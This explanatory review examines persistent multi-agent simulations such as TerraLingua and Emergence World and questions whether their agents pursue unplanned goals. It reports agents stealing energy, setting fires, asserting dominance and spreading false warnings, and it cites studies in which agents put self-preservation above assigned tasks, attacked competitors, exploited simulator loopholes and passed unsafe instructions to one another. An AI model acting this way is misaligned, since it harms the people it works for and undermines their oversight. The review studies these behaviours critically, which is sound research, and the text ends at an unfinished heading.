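# Persistent multi-agent environments for observing unplanned goal-directed behaviour in AI agents

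## What these environments are and why researchers build them

A persistent multi-agent environment is a simulated world that many AI agents share, where the effects of one agent's actions remain for the others to find. In some of these worlds, these effects outlast the agent that caused them. Researchers leave such a world running, often for days, and study the record of what happened to see what the agents do when nobody has set them a task.

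Two such worlds appeared in 2026. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid on which agents look for food, talk, reproduce, die and leave texts behind. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built with more than 40 places, including a town hall where residents can vote on rules and sanctions that then take effect. Both worlds run on large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that respond to text by writing text.

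### Agents, rewards and runs

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including other agents. Many agents learn from a reward, a number that a training program assigns after an action or at the end of a game. Training then changes the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. It is fairly easy to identify the goal such an agent was given, because a programmer specified the reward.

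A language-model agent, by contrast, consists of a model and the ordinary code around it, which van Duijn and colleagues call a "harness". The harness repeatedly sends the model a description of the agent's situation, reads the reply and carries out the action named in it. This description is the prompt. The part that stays the same, called the system prompt, sets out the agent's identity, the rules and the available actions, known as tools. Emergence World has more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the police station to file a complaint.

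The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must also provide memory by storing text and adding it to later prompts. In TerraLingua, this memory is a short note that the agent rewrites every turn. Emergence World's agents have a log of events, a diary and a record of their dealings with each other agent. The model inside a TerraLingua agent never changes while the world runs, and the world contains no reward in the sense above. Food raises an agent's energy and so keeps it alive, but it isn't used to train the model.

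A run is one complete execution of a world from its starting state. For their main study, Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents per copy. Four were homogeneous worlds, in which every agent used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth was a mixed world with all four models. They ran each version several times and report that the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same. Their charts show one representative run per world.

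### One turn in the life of an agent

*TerraLingua* prints the full prompt that an agent named being2 received near the start of its life. The system prompt describes being2 as "an autonomous living being in a 2D grid world". The agent loses one unit of energy per turn and dies at zero. Its remaining time also runs down, and nothing can refill it. It has "no set goal" and may explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else it likes.

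The prompt then gives being2's current situation. Being2 has 59 energy and 99 turns to live. It can see six cells with food worth 10 each, and two other agents, being12 and being15. Being12 has just announced that it is heading for some food, and being15 has said hello to everyone and described itself as friendly. The prompt also lists being2's personality scores, which run from −1 to 1. Its agreeableness is −0.825, near the end that the prompt defines as tough-minded, critical and aggressive. In its note from the previous turn, being2 recorded an attempt to steal 10 energy from being12.

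Five actions are open to it: move one cell, give energy, take energy, create a text, or reproduce. The reply that the paper prints for this turn is to take 20 energy from being12, with no message. (The paper warns that its sample replies do not match its sample prompts one to one, but this one repeats the same food list and the same energy figure.)

A successful theft would gain being2 more energy than walking to the nearest food, and sooner. Stealing 20 energy would leave it with 19 more after one turn, whereas the food is six moves away, so reaching it would use 6 energy and bring in 10. The reply doesn't show whether the model worked this out. Saying that being2 "chose" to steal means only that the model's reply named that action.

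The program that runs the world collects every agent's choice and carries out the choices in random order. If the theft succeeds, being12 loses 20 units of energy, which brings it closer to death, and its next prompt will show the lower figure. Being2's note carries the episode into its own later turns. The earlier theft had already raised being2's energy from 50 to 59, because it gained 10 units and lost 1 to the passing turn.

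The change could have lasted much longer if the reply had asked for a text. Agents in TerraLingua can create an artifact, an object with writing on it that stays in its cell for others to read, edit or destroy. They can also set it never to expire. In another logged exchange, an agent named being11 took energy from being14 at step 3, and being14 took some back. By step 5, being11 was writing an artifact titled interaction_log about their "mutual energy theft". An agent that arrived later could have learned about the quarrel by reading it, without meeting either of them.

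### Why let a world run without a score?

Most tests of AI agents set a task, end at a defined point and produce a score. SWE-bench, a widely used example, gives an agent a software bug and checks whether its fix passes a set of tests. Emergence AI's web page *Emergence World* compares such evaluations to exams: "a discrete task, a clean environment, a score in minutes or hours". These tests are useful because they define a good result in advance and let laboratories that run the same test compare scores. A persistent world has no predefined good result and produces no final score. It runs until the researchers stop it or all the agents die.

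Builders accept this because they think some behaviour needs time to appear. Akkil and colleagues give coalitions, institutions of government and drift (a gradual change in how an agent behaves) as examples. They argue that drift happens because small biases compound. A slight preference for risk affects what an agent does today, those actions fill the memory it reads tomorrow, and other agents react to them in the meantime. Coalitions and institutions also need time, because a rule is hardly an institution until agents have had occasion to keep it or break it.

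Their own study gives this some support. The total number of punches, thefts and arsons climbed quickly and then levelled off in the mixed world, but kept climbing to the end of the 15 days in the Gemini world. A test of a day or two might well have missed the difference.

The same results also weaken the case for runs of several weeks. The whole Grok population was dead within four days. Akkil and colleagues report that the five worlds had visibly diverged within the first week, and they hope that early records will predict late outcomes. The evidence on timing in *TerraLingua* is mixed. In one run, between steps 2603 and 2790, agents wrote a series of orders that all agents report to a "command hub", and manifestos against those orders. Being2 had a lifespan of about 100 steps, so if that run used the same setting, the dispute began some 26 lifetimes after the start. But the paper's examples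 of shared institutions, an energy-sharing portal and a common wiki, date from steps 24 and 30. Long runs may be less useful for seeing whether agents set up an institution than for seeing what happens to it afterwards.

Researchers also build these environments because people already deploy agents that run continuously and meet other agents. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of such systems, describes *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira and colleagues in which six agents ran on separate virtual machines with persistent storage. Unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour spread from one agent to another.

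Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua*, the web page for its world, says that human and AI activity can become indistinguishable on an open feed, whereas the lab's world logs every interaction and admits only authenticated agents. This is a real advantage over watching such agents on the open internet, but it leaves open what an agent's owner told it to do, which matters a good deal once outsiders can bring their own agents.

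### Who decides what counts as a finding

Without a score, somebody has to read the record and judge what is worth reporting. *TerraLingua* treats this as unavoidable because a measure written in advance fixes the ways in which behaviour can be new, while an open-ended world is meant to produce novelty that researchers did not foresee. The paper accepts that novelty and interest depend on the observer. Its observer is another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", which reads the logs after the run and labels events and behaviours using a list. The researchers drew up the list from exploratory runs and then kept it fixed.

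Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators, which they call "a deliberately partial scorecard", but interpreting them still requires judgement. One indicator is the share of votes in favour of proposals. They regard 55 to 85 per cent as healthy and anything higher as a sign that agents approve proposals as a formality. In the Claude world, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. This is well above the healthy range, yet the researchers rate the Claude world's governance "strong" in their summary table and give its key trait as stability. They argue that so many votes suggest active participation. That may be true, but the same figures could equally mean that ten copies of one model simply agreed with each other for two weeks.

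Another difficulty is that a run produces far more text than anyone will read, and the public sees only a handful of selected episodes. *TerraLingua* openly describes its sample replies as chosen to show interesting or characteristic behaviour. Such an episode shows that something can happen in one of these worlds, but researchers need counts and repeated runs to learn how often it happens and whether it would happen again from the same start.

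### Where the idea comes from

Researchers pursued this aim before language models existed. Taylor's *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014) describes how Ray's Tierra, an artificial-life system from the early 1990s, filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs. Parasites that nobody had written evolved among them, but every run eventually stalled. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning put many reward-trained agents into shared environments such as Melting Pot (2021). Smallville, a simulated town built at Stanford in 2023 and also called Generative Agents, used a language model with a memory for each resident. Project Sid (2024) put large populations of language-model agents into the game Minecraft. Akkil and colleagues report that Smallville ran for at most seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours. In July 2026, Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* invited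 anyone to add an agent to a world that was already running.

### The claim

These worlds have drawn attention for the claim that their agents pursue goals nobody gave them. Cognizant AI Lab, which built one, comes close to saying this. It had expected its agents to compete and coordinate, but writes that the manifestos, challenges to authority and misinformation that emerged surprised the team. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*, a Romanian news report on Emergence World, stresses that nobody explicitly programmed the alliances, thefts and love affairs in it. A stronger claim is that agents put a goal of their own ahead of one they were given. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life with language models, cites a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which agents short of resources could put self-preservation before their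 assigned tasks, even attacking competitors.

The usual claim is that researchers have *observed* *learning* agents in *persistent* worlds showing *unplanned*, *goal-directed* behaviour. Each of these words is open to dispute. "Persistent" can refer to the agents' memories or to the world itself; Smallville's residents had memories, but *TerraLingua* describes their town as largely static. "Learning" is an odd word for agents whose models never change during a run. "Observed" may mean that a person read the log or that a second language model labelled it.

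The term "unplanned" is harder to apply. Nobody told being2 to rob its neighbour, but the designers put theft on its list of actions, gave it an aggressive temperament and mentioned fighting among the things it might like to do. Emergence World's designers gave the agents a tool for arson but also told them, in several places, not to commit it. Whether the fires that followed were unplanned depends on whether one gives more weight to the tool or to the instruction.

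A single episode cannot show that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed, because a theft that serves survival and a theft that serves nothing look the same in the log. Journalists have tended to assume a goal anyway. Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, attributes even self-destruction to a survival goal. The GPT-5-mini world fits that explanation poorly. Its agents had the same rules and the same need for energy as the others, but according to Antena 3 they committed only two crimes, failed to take the steps that would have kept them alive, and were dead within seven days.

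## Persistence, scarcity and objects that outlast their makers

"Persistent" can describe four things about a simulated world. Its state can carry over from turn to turn, so that food an agent ate yesterday is still gone today. An agent's memory can carry over too. A population can continue while its members die, as long as they have offspring. And objects can remain after the agents that made them die.

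Suppose an agent eats the only apple in an orchard. If the apple is still missing on the next turn, the orchard's state persists, even if the agent has forgotten eating it. If the program replaces the apple every night but the agent keeps a diary, the agent's memory persists and the orchard's state does not. If the agent dies and leaves a daughter with no diary, the population persists, but the daughter has to discover for herself that the tree is empty. If the agent had left a note on the trunk, the daughter could learn this from the note even after her parent's death.

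Actual worlds mix these properties. Smallville's 25 residents remembered one another, but Cognizant AI Lab notes that they faced no death or shortage. The lab's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes Haunted Hollow, a Halloween variant of TerraLingua in which 16 residents lived on candy. Each step used one unit of energy, and each candy restored six. A resident that ran out became a ghost, which could drift through walls and curse the living. The residents had short private memories and could put up signs for anyone to read or rewrite, but the lab does not list reproduction among their actions. So records persisted without turnover in the population. One house owner kept a public log of visitors, in which his entry on a mummy changed from suspicious to confirmed deceiver.

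The research version of TerraLingua has all four kinds of persistence, although its agents remember very little. In the standard setup, an agent keeps a record of its previous turn and a note of about 150 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). It has to get any other information from what it can see, what its neighbours tell it and what others have written down.

### The rules of TerraLingua

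The world in *TerraLingua* is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an agent that walks off the right-hand side comes back on the left, as the edges are joined. Twenty agents start in random cells, each with 50 energy and 100 steps to live. They see only what lies within a fixed distance. The coordinates in the paper's examples never go beyond six cells in any direction. If that is the limit, an agent sees 169 of the 2,500 cells, or about 7 per cent.

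An agent eats by stepping into a cell that contains food. Uneaten food has a fixed chance of spoiling at each step. An agent can also give energy to any agent in view, or take some or all of that agent's energy. The victim has no action for blocking a theft, but it can move away or take the energy back.

Reproduction needs only one parent, which uses 50 energy and can give the child additional energy. The child inherits the parent's personality scores, but each score has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each generation therefore adds a variance of 0.045 (half of 0.3 squared), compared with a variance of 0.333 among the founders, whose scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Ignoring the limits at −1 and 1, seven or eight generations of mutation produce as much variation along a family line as there was among all the founders, so a family's temperament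 persists for a while and then mostly disappears. The scores also affect behaviour only through the prompt, and the model may or may not act on them.

Artifacts hold up to 500 tokens of text, and agents can carry them or hand them to others. An agent can see an artifact's name from a distance but can read its content only when carrying it or standing in the same cell. Artifacts can influence the agents that read them but have no physical effects. For example, one agent wrote an artifact called "Energy Sharing Hub" with the instruction "Activate to transfer 10 energy", but no such action exists.

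Where an artifact lies also affects what it means. Every agent counts its own cell as (0,0), so the same food has different coordinates for agents in different cells. An artifact that reads "Food is at (6,6)" can still help a later agent, because that agent has to stand where the writer stood to read it. If an agent moves the artifact, the coordinates point to the wrong place. They also go out of date once an agent eats the food. General advice, such as an appeal to share energy, has neither problem.

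### What one life costs

The energy figures in the paper's appendix are enough to calculate how much food an agent needs. An agent that starts with 50 energy and uses 1 per turn dies at step 50 if it finds no food, halfway through its maximum lifespan. To live all 100 steps it needs another 50 energy, or five pieces of food at the example prompt's value of 10 each. Producing one child uses another 50. An agent that lives all 100 steps and has one child therefore needs ten pieces of food, or one every ten steps on average.

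Parents need more energy to reproduce if they give their child extra. In one logged reply, an agent named Helper2_Offspring2 gives its child 30 energy on top of the basic 50, so that birth used as much energy as staying alive for 80 turns.

Only food adds energy to the population, while theft and gifts move it between agents. Twenty agents use 20 energy per step, so together they must eat two pieces of food per step, however they share it. A thief can outlive its neighbours, but the population will starve if every agent steals instead of foraging.

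These calculations change near the end of an agent's fixed lifespan, when it has no time left to use its energy. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes one agent at this point that gave 10 energy to being1 and said farewell, and another that left an artifact reading "I WAS HERE", followed by its name. The lab stresses that nothing in the system required such artifacts and that they brought no direct survival advantage. It says they appeared to function as legacy markers, left by agents that recognised their limited lifespan.

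A less dramatic explanation is possible. A dying agent loses nothing by giving its energy away and has little reason to look for more food, and writing uses no energy in the standard setup. Its prompt calls it a living being and shows how many turns remain, and language models learn from text that contains many farewells. The deadline may well have led to these messages, but researchers would need to run the same world without a fixed lifespan to check this, and they have not reported doing so.

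### Eight versions of the world

The researchers varied memory, personality, the prompt, artifacts and food. They ran eight versions of the world five times each, from different random starting points, for up to 3,000 steps. All the agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.

The standard version, called core, has scarce food in a few clusters, personality scores, one turn of history and free artifacts that everyone can read. Its system prompt ends with the paragraph telling agents that they have no set goal. The no-motivation version deletes that paragraph, and the creative version replaces it with one describing the agent as "driven by a desire to create and innovate".

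In the long-memory version, agents see their last 20 turns instead of one. In the unreadable-artifacts version, they can create artifacts but can't perceive them afterwards. The abundance version spreads plentiful food evenly across the grid and also shows agents their last 20 turns.

The table below shows the averages for these six versions. The chain column gives the length of the longest series of artifacts in which each one builds on an earlier one. The paper has no chain figure for the creative version.

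| Version | Survival in steps | Survival in full lifespans | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreadable artifacts | 2,250.6 | 22.5 | 3.29 | 51 |
| Core | 1,671.4 | 16.7 | 5.31 | 175 |
| No motivation | 1,589.8 | 15.9 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Long memory | 755.2 | 7.6 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Abundance | 418.6 | 4.2 | 3.70 | 102 |
| Creative | 107.8 | 1.1 | 9.62 | – |

The other two versions removed the personality scores and deducted 10 energy per artifact. The paper charts their survival without stating the averages, but it identifies the deduction as a cause of rapid extinction. An agent that wrote as many artifacts as one in the core version would use about 53 energy over its lifetime, more than its entire starting supply.

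The researchers conclude that the core condition balanced survival and creative output. They think a longer history overloaded the agents, the creative prompt made them neglect survival, and having no motivation left them with little to write.

Five runs per version is a small sample when outcomes vary this much. If one run reaches the 3,000-step limit instead of dying out at step 100, the average rises by 580 steps. The unreadable-artifacts version outlasted core by 579 steps, so one such run could account for the whole difference. The gap between core and no motivation is only 82 steps. Core's leads over long memory and abundance are more reliable, since the first would take at least two such runs to produce and the second would take three. The paper plots individual runs but doesn't test whether the differences in survival are statistically significant.

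### What the prompts changed

The creative result is the easiest to explain. None of the founders could live past step 100, and the population lasted only slightly longer, 107.8 steps on average. Some founders must have found food, because their starting energy would have lasted only 50 steps, but they hardly ever reproduced. The AI Anthropologist, the second language model that labels the logs, recorded 0.018 births per agent, or roughly two births across all five runs of about 20 agents each.

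The paper interprets this as evidence that "excessive external motivation destabilizes the ecology", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one paragraph in a prompt. Agents were told to balance survival with creative expression, but not to keep the population going. An agent that lived out its years while writing nearly ten artifacts had arguably followed those instructions.

The no-motivation result has a similar problem. Agents in no-motivation wrote less than half as many artifacts as those in core, which the researchers attribute to insufficient motivation. But the paragraph they deleted also listed "artifact effects" among the things to discover. Without this hint, agents had one less reason to experiment with artifacts, so the drop may be weak evidence about motivation in general.

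### Longer memory or more food?

The core and long memory conditions differ only in how much history the agents see. The long-memory populations died out in less than half the time the core-memory populations took. The paper attributes this to "cognitive load", meaning that agents made less stable decisions when the prompt contained more text. This is plausible for a model of this size, though a model that handles long prompts better might benefit from the extra history. According to its web page, *TerraLingua*, the public version of the world accepts models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and the 2026 paper's result may not apply to them.

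The abundance populations died even sooner than the long-memory populations, lasting 419 steps rather than 755. Cognitive load can't explain the difference, because both had 20 turns of history. The abundance populations also had much more food, so either the extra food somehow made survival harder or the difference is due to chance. It is small enough that one unusual run could have caused it.

The experiment has no version with plentiful food and one turn of history, so any difference between the core and abundance versions could be due to the food, the longer history or the combination. Comparing the abundance version with the long memory version is better because both have the same length of history, although the food still differs in amount and distribution.

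Agents gave energy away more often in the long-memory and abundance versions than in the others. Agents in both versions had a longer history, which is a better explanation for the gifts than plenty. Agents that can see who helped them over the last 20 turns are better able to return the favour.

The results on aggression are harder to interpret because the AI Anthropologist labelled individual agents and groups separately. Among individual agents, aggression was most common when artifacts were unreadable, at 0.12 labels per agent, compared with 0.093 in the abundance condition. The record of actions, which doesn't depend on these labels, also shows that agents took energy from one another far more often when they couldn't read artifacts. The researchers suggest that agents resorted to competing directly for energy because they had no shared texts to coordinate around.

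Among groups, aggression was most common when resources were abundant, at 0.33 labels per group. Displays of dominance reached 0.367. One agent took 20 energy from another and announced that it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". The group and individual figures are on different scales, so 0.33 does not mean that groups were nearly three times as aggressive as individual agents. The program grouped agents by how much they interacted and counted thefts as interaction, so two agents that kept robbing each other could end up in the same group.

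According to the paper, plentiful food reduced the pressure to survive and encouraged agents to defend territory instead of cooperating. Some evidence supports a role for food, since group aggression was higher in the abundance condition than in the long memory condition, where agents had just as much history. But this comparison covers only agents with a long history, and the even spread of food may have mattered more than the quantity. Agents in the abundance condition may also have fought more because they had more contact with outsiders. In that condition, 68 per cent of agents' interactions stayed within their own group, about a quarter less than in the core condition.

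### Building on earlier artifacts

The researchers also make a larger claim about culture. They argue that agents build on one another's artifacts when they can read them, and that knowledge accumulates as a result. To measure this, the AI Anthropologist linked each artifact to any earlier ones that its writer had reused, modified or taken ideas from. The researchers kept the links that it rated at least 0.7 out of 1 for confidence. In one chain from a core run, notes about first meetings led to a list of shared projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy and eventually to a master plan.

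The strongest evidence is the difference between core and the version with unreadable artifacts. The longest chains averaged 175 artifacts in core but only 51 in the unreadable version, even though its populations survived longest and produced many artifacts. Still, 51 is surprisingly high when no agent could read an artifact. Agents might have passed ideas on through messages or remembered what they had written themselves, or the AI Anthropologist might have identified links that didn't exist. The same causes may account for some of the 175 in core.

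The figures for long memory fit the paper's argument less well. The paper says that a longer history "did not improve cultural development", yet the long-memory runs produced the longest chains, averaging 200, even though they lasted less than half as long as the core runs. Dividing chain length by survival gives about 26 links per 100 steps for long memory, 24 for abundance, 10 for core and for no motivation, and 2 for unreadable artifacts. These rates are crude, because chains need not grow steadily, but they suggest that the abundance chains were short mainly because the populations died early.

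The paper's preferred measure divides each chain's depth by the longest chain in the same run. Core scores highest on this measure because a larger share of its artifacts lie deep in a chain relative to that maximum. Which version accumulated most therefore depends on the measure. The labelling could also favour long memory, because the AI Anthropologist saw what the writer remembered from previous turns, and 20 turns of history offer more possible ancestors than one turn does.

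A long chain of artifacts built on one another doesn't necessarily mean progress. Cognizant AI Lab describes a run in which rival factions captured and recaptured an artifact named alliance_marker 31 times by overwriting it. Since modifying an artifact can count as building on it, these overwrites could add dozens of links without adding any knowledge. The lab's example of a survival guide is more convincing evidence of progress, because later versions combined advice from several earlier guides.

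The researchers also scored how complex the artifacts were, using measures such as rare vocabulary and nested sentences. Core scored 0.68 and the unreadable-artifacts version 0.60, as one would expect if reading helps agents build on earlier work. But the creative version scored highest, at 0.73, even though its founders had almost no descendants. Evidently, a prompt asking for creativity can produce complex writing without culture accumulated over generations.

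### When shared artifacts do harm

Populations survived longest when their agents couldn't read artifacts. The researchers think this was probably because those agents had less to process. The difference may be due to chance, as the earlier calculation shows. Another possible explanation is that artifacts can spread bad advice.

Cognizant AI Lab describes one run that began with an artifact warning of "unknown dangers", but does not say which version the run belonged to. By step 9, an artifact warned agents not to approach food. By step 35, the warning had become "ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL". There was no danger, but agents kept rewriting the warning and gave one another energy to keep producing it. The population starved although food was plentiful. At step 35, a founder that had eaten nothing and received no energy from other agents would have had 15 turns to live.

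The warning's general wording may have helped it spread. A note about food at particular coordinates stops being useful when someone moves or eats the food, whereas a warning about "all food areas" applies everywhere. Agents that obeyed the warning also couldn't discover that it was false, because they never tried the food. The lab treats the case as an example of how persistent shared memory can sustain a harmful belief.

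Yet the panic peaked within 35 steps, well inside a single lifespan, so the agents that wrote the warnings could all still have been alive. This run shows what can happen when agents read and repeat one another's warnings, but the warnings did not need to outlast their writers to cause damage.

### Does it matter that artifacts outlast their makers?

Other cases depend more clearly on artifacts surviving. The lab reports that one community organised its energy sharing around an artifact named CollaborationStrategy01 for more than 35 generations. Elsewhere, agents found food by following path markers that earlier agents had left.

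An artifact can survive without being widely read. On average, 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of those outside. These figures partly reflect how the program defined communities, because it gave heavy weight to exchanges of artifacts when grouping agents. Under the rules in the paper, an artifact can also expire, and any agent that reaches it can rewrite or destroy it, although the lab writes on its web page for the public world, *TerraLingua*, that everything an agent created remains after its death. Visitors to the public world can also add artifacts, so a newly arrived agent may learn from a text that no agent wrote.

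The comparison with unreadable artifacts can't show how much this inheritance matters, because it prevented agents from reading the work of living neighbours as well as that of the dead. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep each artifact readable while its maker lived and delete it when the maker died. If the chains still grew as long as they did in core, agents would have needed artifacts only to communicate with the living.

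## How the agents learn and where their goals come from

An agent in TerraLingua may find food more easily after reading a dead agent's survival guide, even though its model has not changed. People call this learning, but they also use the word when a training program adjusts a neural network and when a population changes because some members leave more offspring. A goal would have to come from a different source in each case.

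A neural network turns an input, such as what an agent can see, into an action. The action depends on the network's weights, the numbers inside it, which training by reward adjusts. Under selection, an agent keeps the weights it started with, but its children receive slightly altered copies, and weights that help agents reproduce become more common. A typical world of language-model agents uses neither training by reward nor selection, so only the text that the model reads changes, including the personality scores that children inherit in TerraLingua.

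### One reward, six strategies

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used rewards to train agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers had to stand still while the hiders prepared, and neither team earned rewards.

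In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps even though the reward included no points for using them.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
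| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After box surfing |

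These counts are approximate. In a separate measurement with the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million games to reach the fourth strategy.

Each strategy changed the problem for the other team. Once hiders built forts, chasing no longer worked, and a seeker that happened to use a ramp to get over a wall scored points that other seekers missed. Training made this behaviour more frequent until seekers used ramps routinely, and hiders then earned reward for putting the ramps out of reach. Researchers call this process an autocurriculum because competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other without anyone designing the sequence.

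Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, but seekers then took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort. The program let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box and holding it could move both at once. Some hiders also fled the play area, shielded by boxes. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, acknowledges in its account of the project that it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies.

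The surfing was unplanned in a fairly strong sense, since the designers had neither rewarded it directly nor known it was possible. But surfing on boxes helped seekers find hiders, which was the goal the designers had chosen for them.

Tests by Baker and colleagues give little reason to think that training also turned fort building, the most obvious candidate, from a means into a general aim of building shelters. They gave trained agents five new tasks, one of which was to build a shelter around a cylinder. After further training on that task, the hide-and-seek agents did no better than agents that started with random weights, and they learned slightly more slowly. On three other tasks, they slightly outperformed both these agents and a second comparison group. The researchers think the hide-and-seek agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. The shelter result doesn't rule out a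 goal of building shelters, because agents can have a goal without the skill to achieve it.

Hide-and-seek is an awkward example of a persistent world because every game began with a new layout, so no fort lasted longer than 240 steps. Only the agents' weights carried over, and they took millions of games to change noticeably. The sequence of strategies also depended on the set-up. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the layouts less. When they cut the amount of experience behind each update to a quarter of the default, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away.

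### Rewarding survival alone

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) used a persistent world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, which many players share and which continue when any one player leaves. Agents needed food and water and could attack one another. When a forest tile ran out of food, it had a 2.5 per cent chance of growing more on each tick, or time step, so it stayed bare for 40 ticks on average. When agents died, new ones controlled by the same networks replaced them.

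An agent received 1 point for every tick it stayed alive and nothing for anything else. Training discounted future points by 1 per cent per tick, so a point 100 ticks away counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a point 300 ticks away about 5 per cent as much. Training therefore mostly rewarded surviving the next few hundred ticks, although "survive" is a fair description of the goal the designers gave.

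Agents earned no points for exploring, but on a fixed map they covered more ground when more of them were alive at once. Suarez and colleagues attribute this to competition, because an agent that stays in a crowd has to share its food. When they trained up to eight separate networks in one world, agents with different networks tended to settle in different regions. Agents that share a network can't outcompete one another, so they benefit from finding an area that can feed them all.

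The evidence that larger populations produce better agents is less clear. When the researchers merged populations from different experiments, agents from larger populations always lived longer. But the smallest population had 16 agents and one network, while the largest had 128 agents and eight networks, so this tournament can't separate the effects of crowding and variety. On randomly generated maps, every population explored well, and the effect of crowding on exploration was harder to see. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) repeats the findings about exploration and regions, but they come from the earlier version of the world, so they aren't independent confirmation.

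Exploration here, like fort building, was a learned means to a given end. The designers also hoped for it. They adjusted the rules several times before settling on them, and they describe competition as magnifying what an environment already offers. They accept that their approach may look like cherry-picking, since the point of game design is to choose rules that lead to complex play. "Unplanned" can therefore mean that nobody specified a behaviour, even if the designers kept changing the world until something like it was likely to appear.

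*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a competition in a later version of Neural MMO, where 128 agents from 16 teams could fight and trade. The environment accepts any program as an agent, including one that doesn't learn, so an observer who sees an agent make a clever trade would need to know whether it had learned to do so or was following a rule its programmer wrote.

### Selection without a reward

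In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used no reward. Their largest worlds had more than a million cells and over 60,000 agents. Each agent had a small neural network without memory, so its actions could depend only on its current sensor readings. A child inherited its parent's weights with small random changes, and no agent's weights changed during its life.

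Agents needed water, energy and biomass, a material they had to collect to reproduce. The total biomass in the world never changed. On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents sometimes wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run, this slowly moved nearly all the biomass out of the water, and the population died out at about step 185,000.

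In another run, Bejjani and colleagues gave agents a compass. Around step 150,000, some agents began walking inland, eating the biomass that dead agents had left and returning to the sea, which the researchers call "mining". By step 200,000 the agents had cleared the beach, and the population then remained fairly stable until the run ended at step 2,000,000.

The researchers counted a run as having mining if the biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. This fall shows that agents were removing biomass, but the description of how they did it comes from watching the runs. In worlds 512 cells wide, mining appeared in all four runs with a compass and none of the four without. In a later analysis of 192 runs in two sizes of world, populations with a compass began mining at about 35 times the rate of those without (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 14 to 89). Populations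 in the larger world began at about 6 times the rate of those in the smaller one, perhaps because more agents produce more mutations.

That is strong evidence that the compass and the size of the world matter, though not that agents in larger worlds mined more thoroughly. In the biggest worlds, 1,024 cells wide, all four compass runs passed the threshold, but their first falls in land biomass were only 11 to 16 per cent, compared with 35 to 49 per cent in worlds 256 cells wide.

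The designers specified no final aim, so mining is unplanned in a stronger sense than fort building. They did decide what an agent needs to reproduce, and they supplied the compass. Selection only makes some weights more common than others, which is not the same as giving the agents the goal of survival. In the beach run without a compass, agents kept stranding the biomass they all needed until the population died out.

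An individual miner is a better candidate for having a goal. It can't remember a plan to go home, but its weights might send it inland when it carries plenty of water and back to sea when it runs low, so that it keeps returning to the water. Alternatively, it might follow something closer to a fixed rule about compass directions. Researchers could test this by moving the sea to the other side of the map.

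On other maps, survival may depend on whether agents can reach water by always walking in the same direction. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and all eight compass populations survived. Around a lake or a channel, it doesn't, and three of the eight compass populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and four runs per map are too few to support a much stronger claim.

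The evidence on sight also mixes measurement and interpretation. In ocean worlds 512 cells wide, agents that could see their surroundings spent 53 per cent of their actions eating and 26 per cent moving, compared with 40 and 42 per cent for agents that couldn't. Populations with sight were also more than twice as large. These figures support the claim that agents evolved to use sight to find food.

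The claim that the agents evolved to hunt is weaker. Agents with sight attacked less often but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. These figures don't show whether the attackers then ate what the dead had been carrying. In worlds 128 cells wide, blind agents killed more per attack on average, 0.85 against 0.78. An attack hits every agent in a block of nine cells, and the researchers saw blind agents gathering in dense clusters, where even a badly aimed attack can kill. The researchers acknowledge that such factors make the cause hard to determine.

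### Farming in JaxLife

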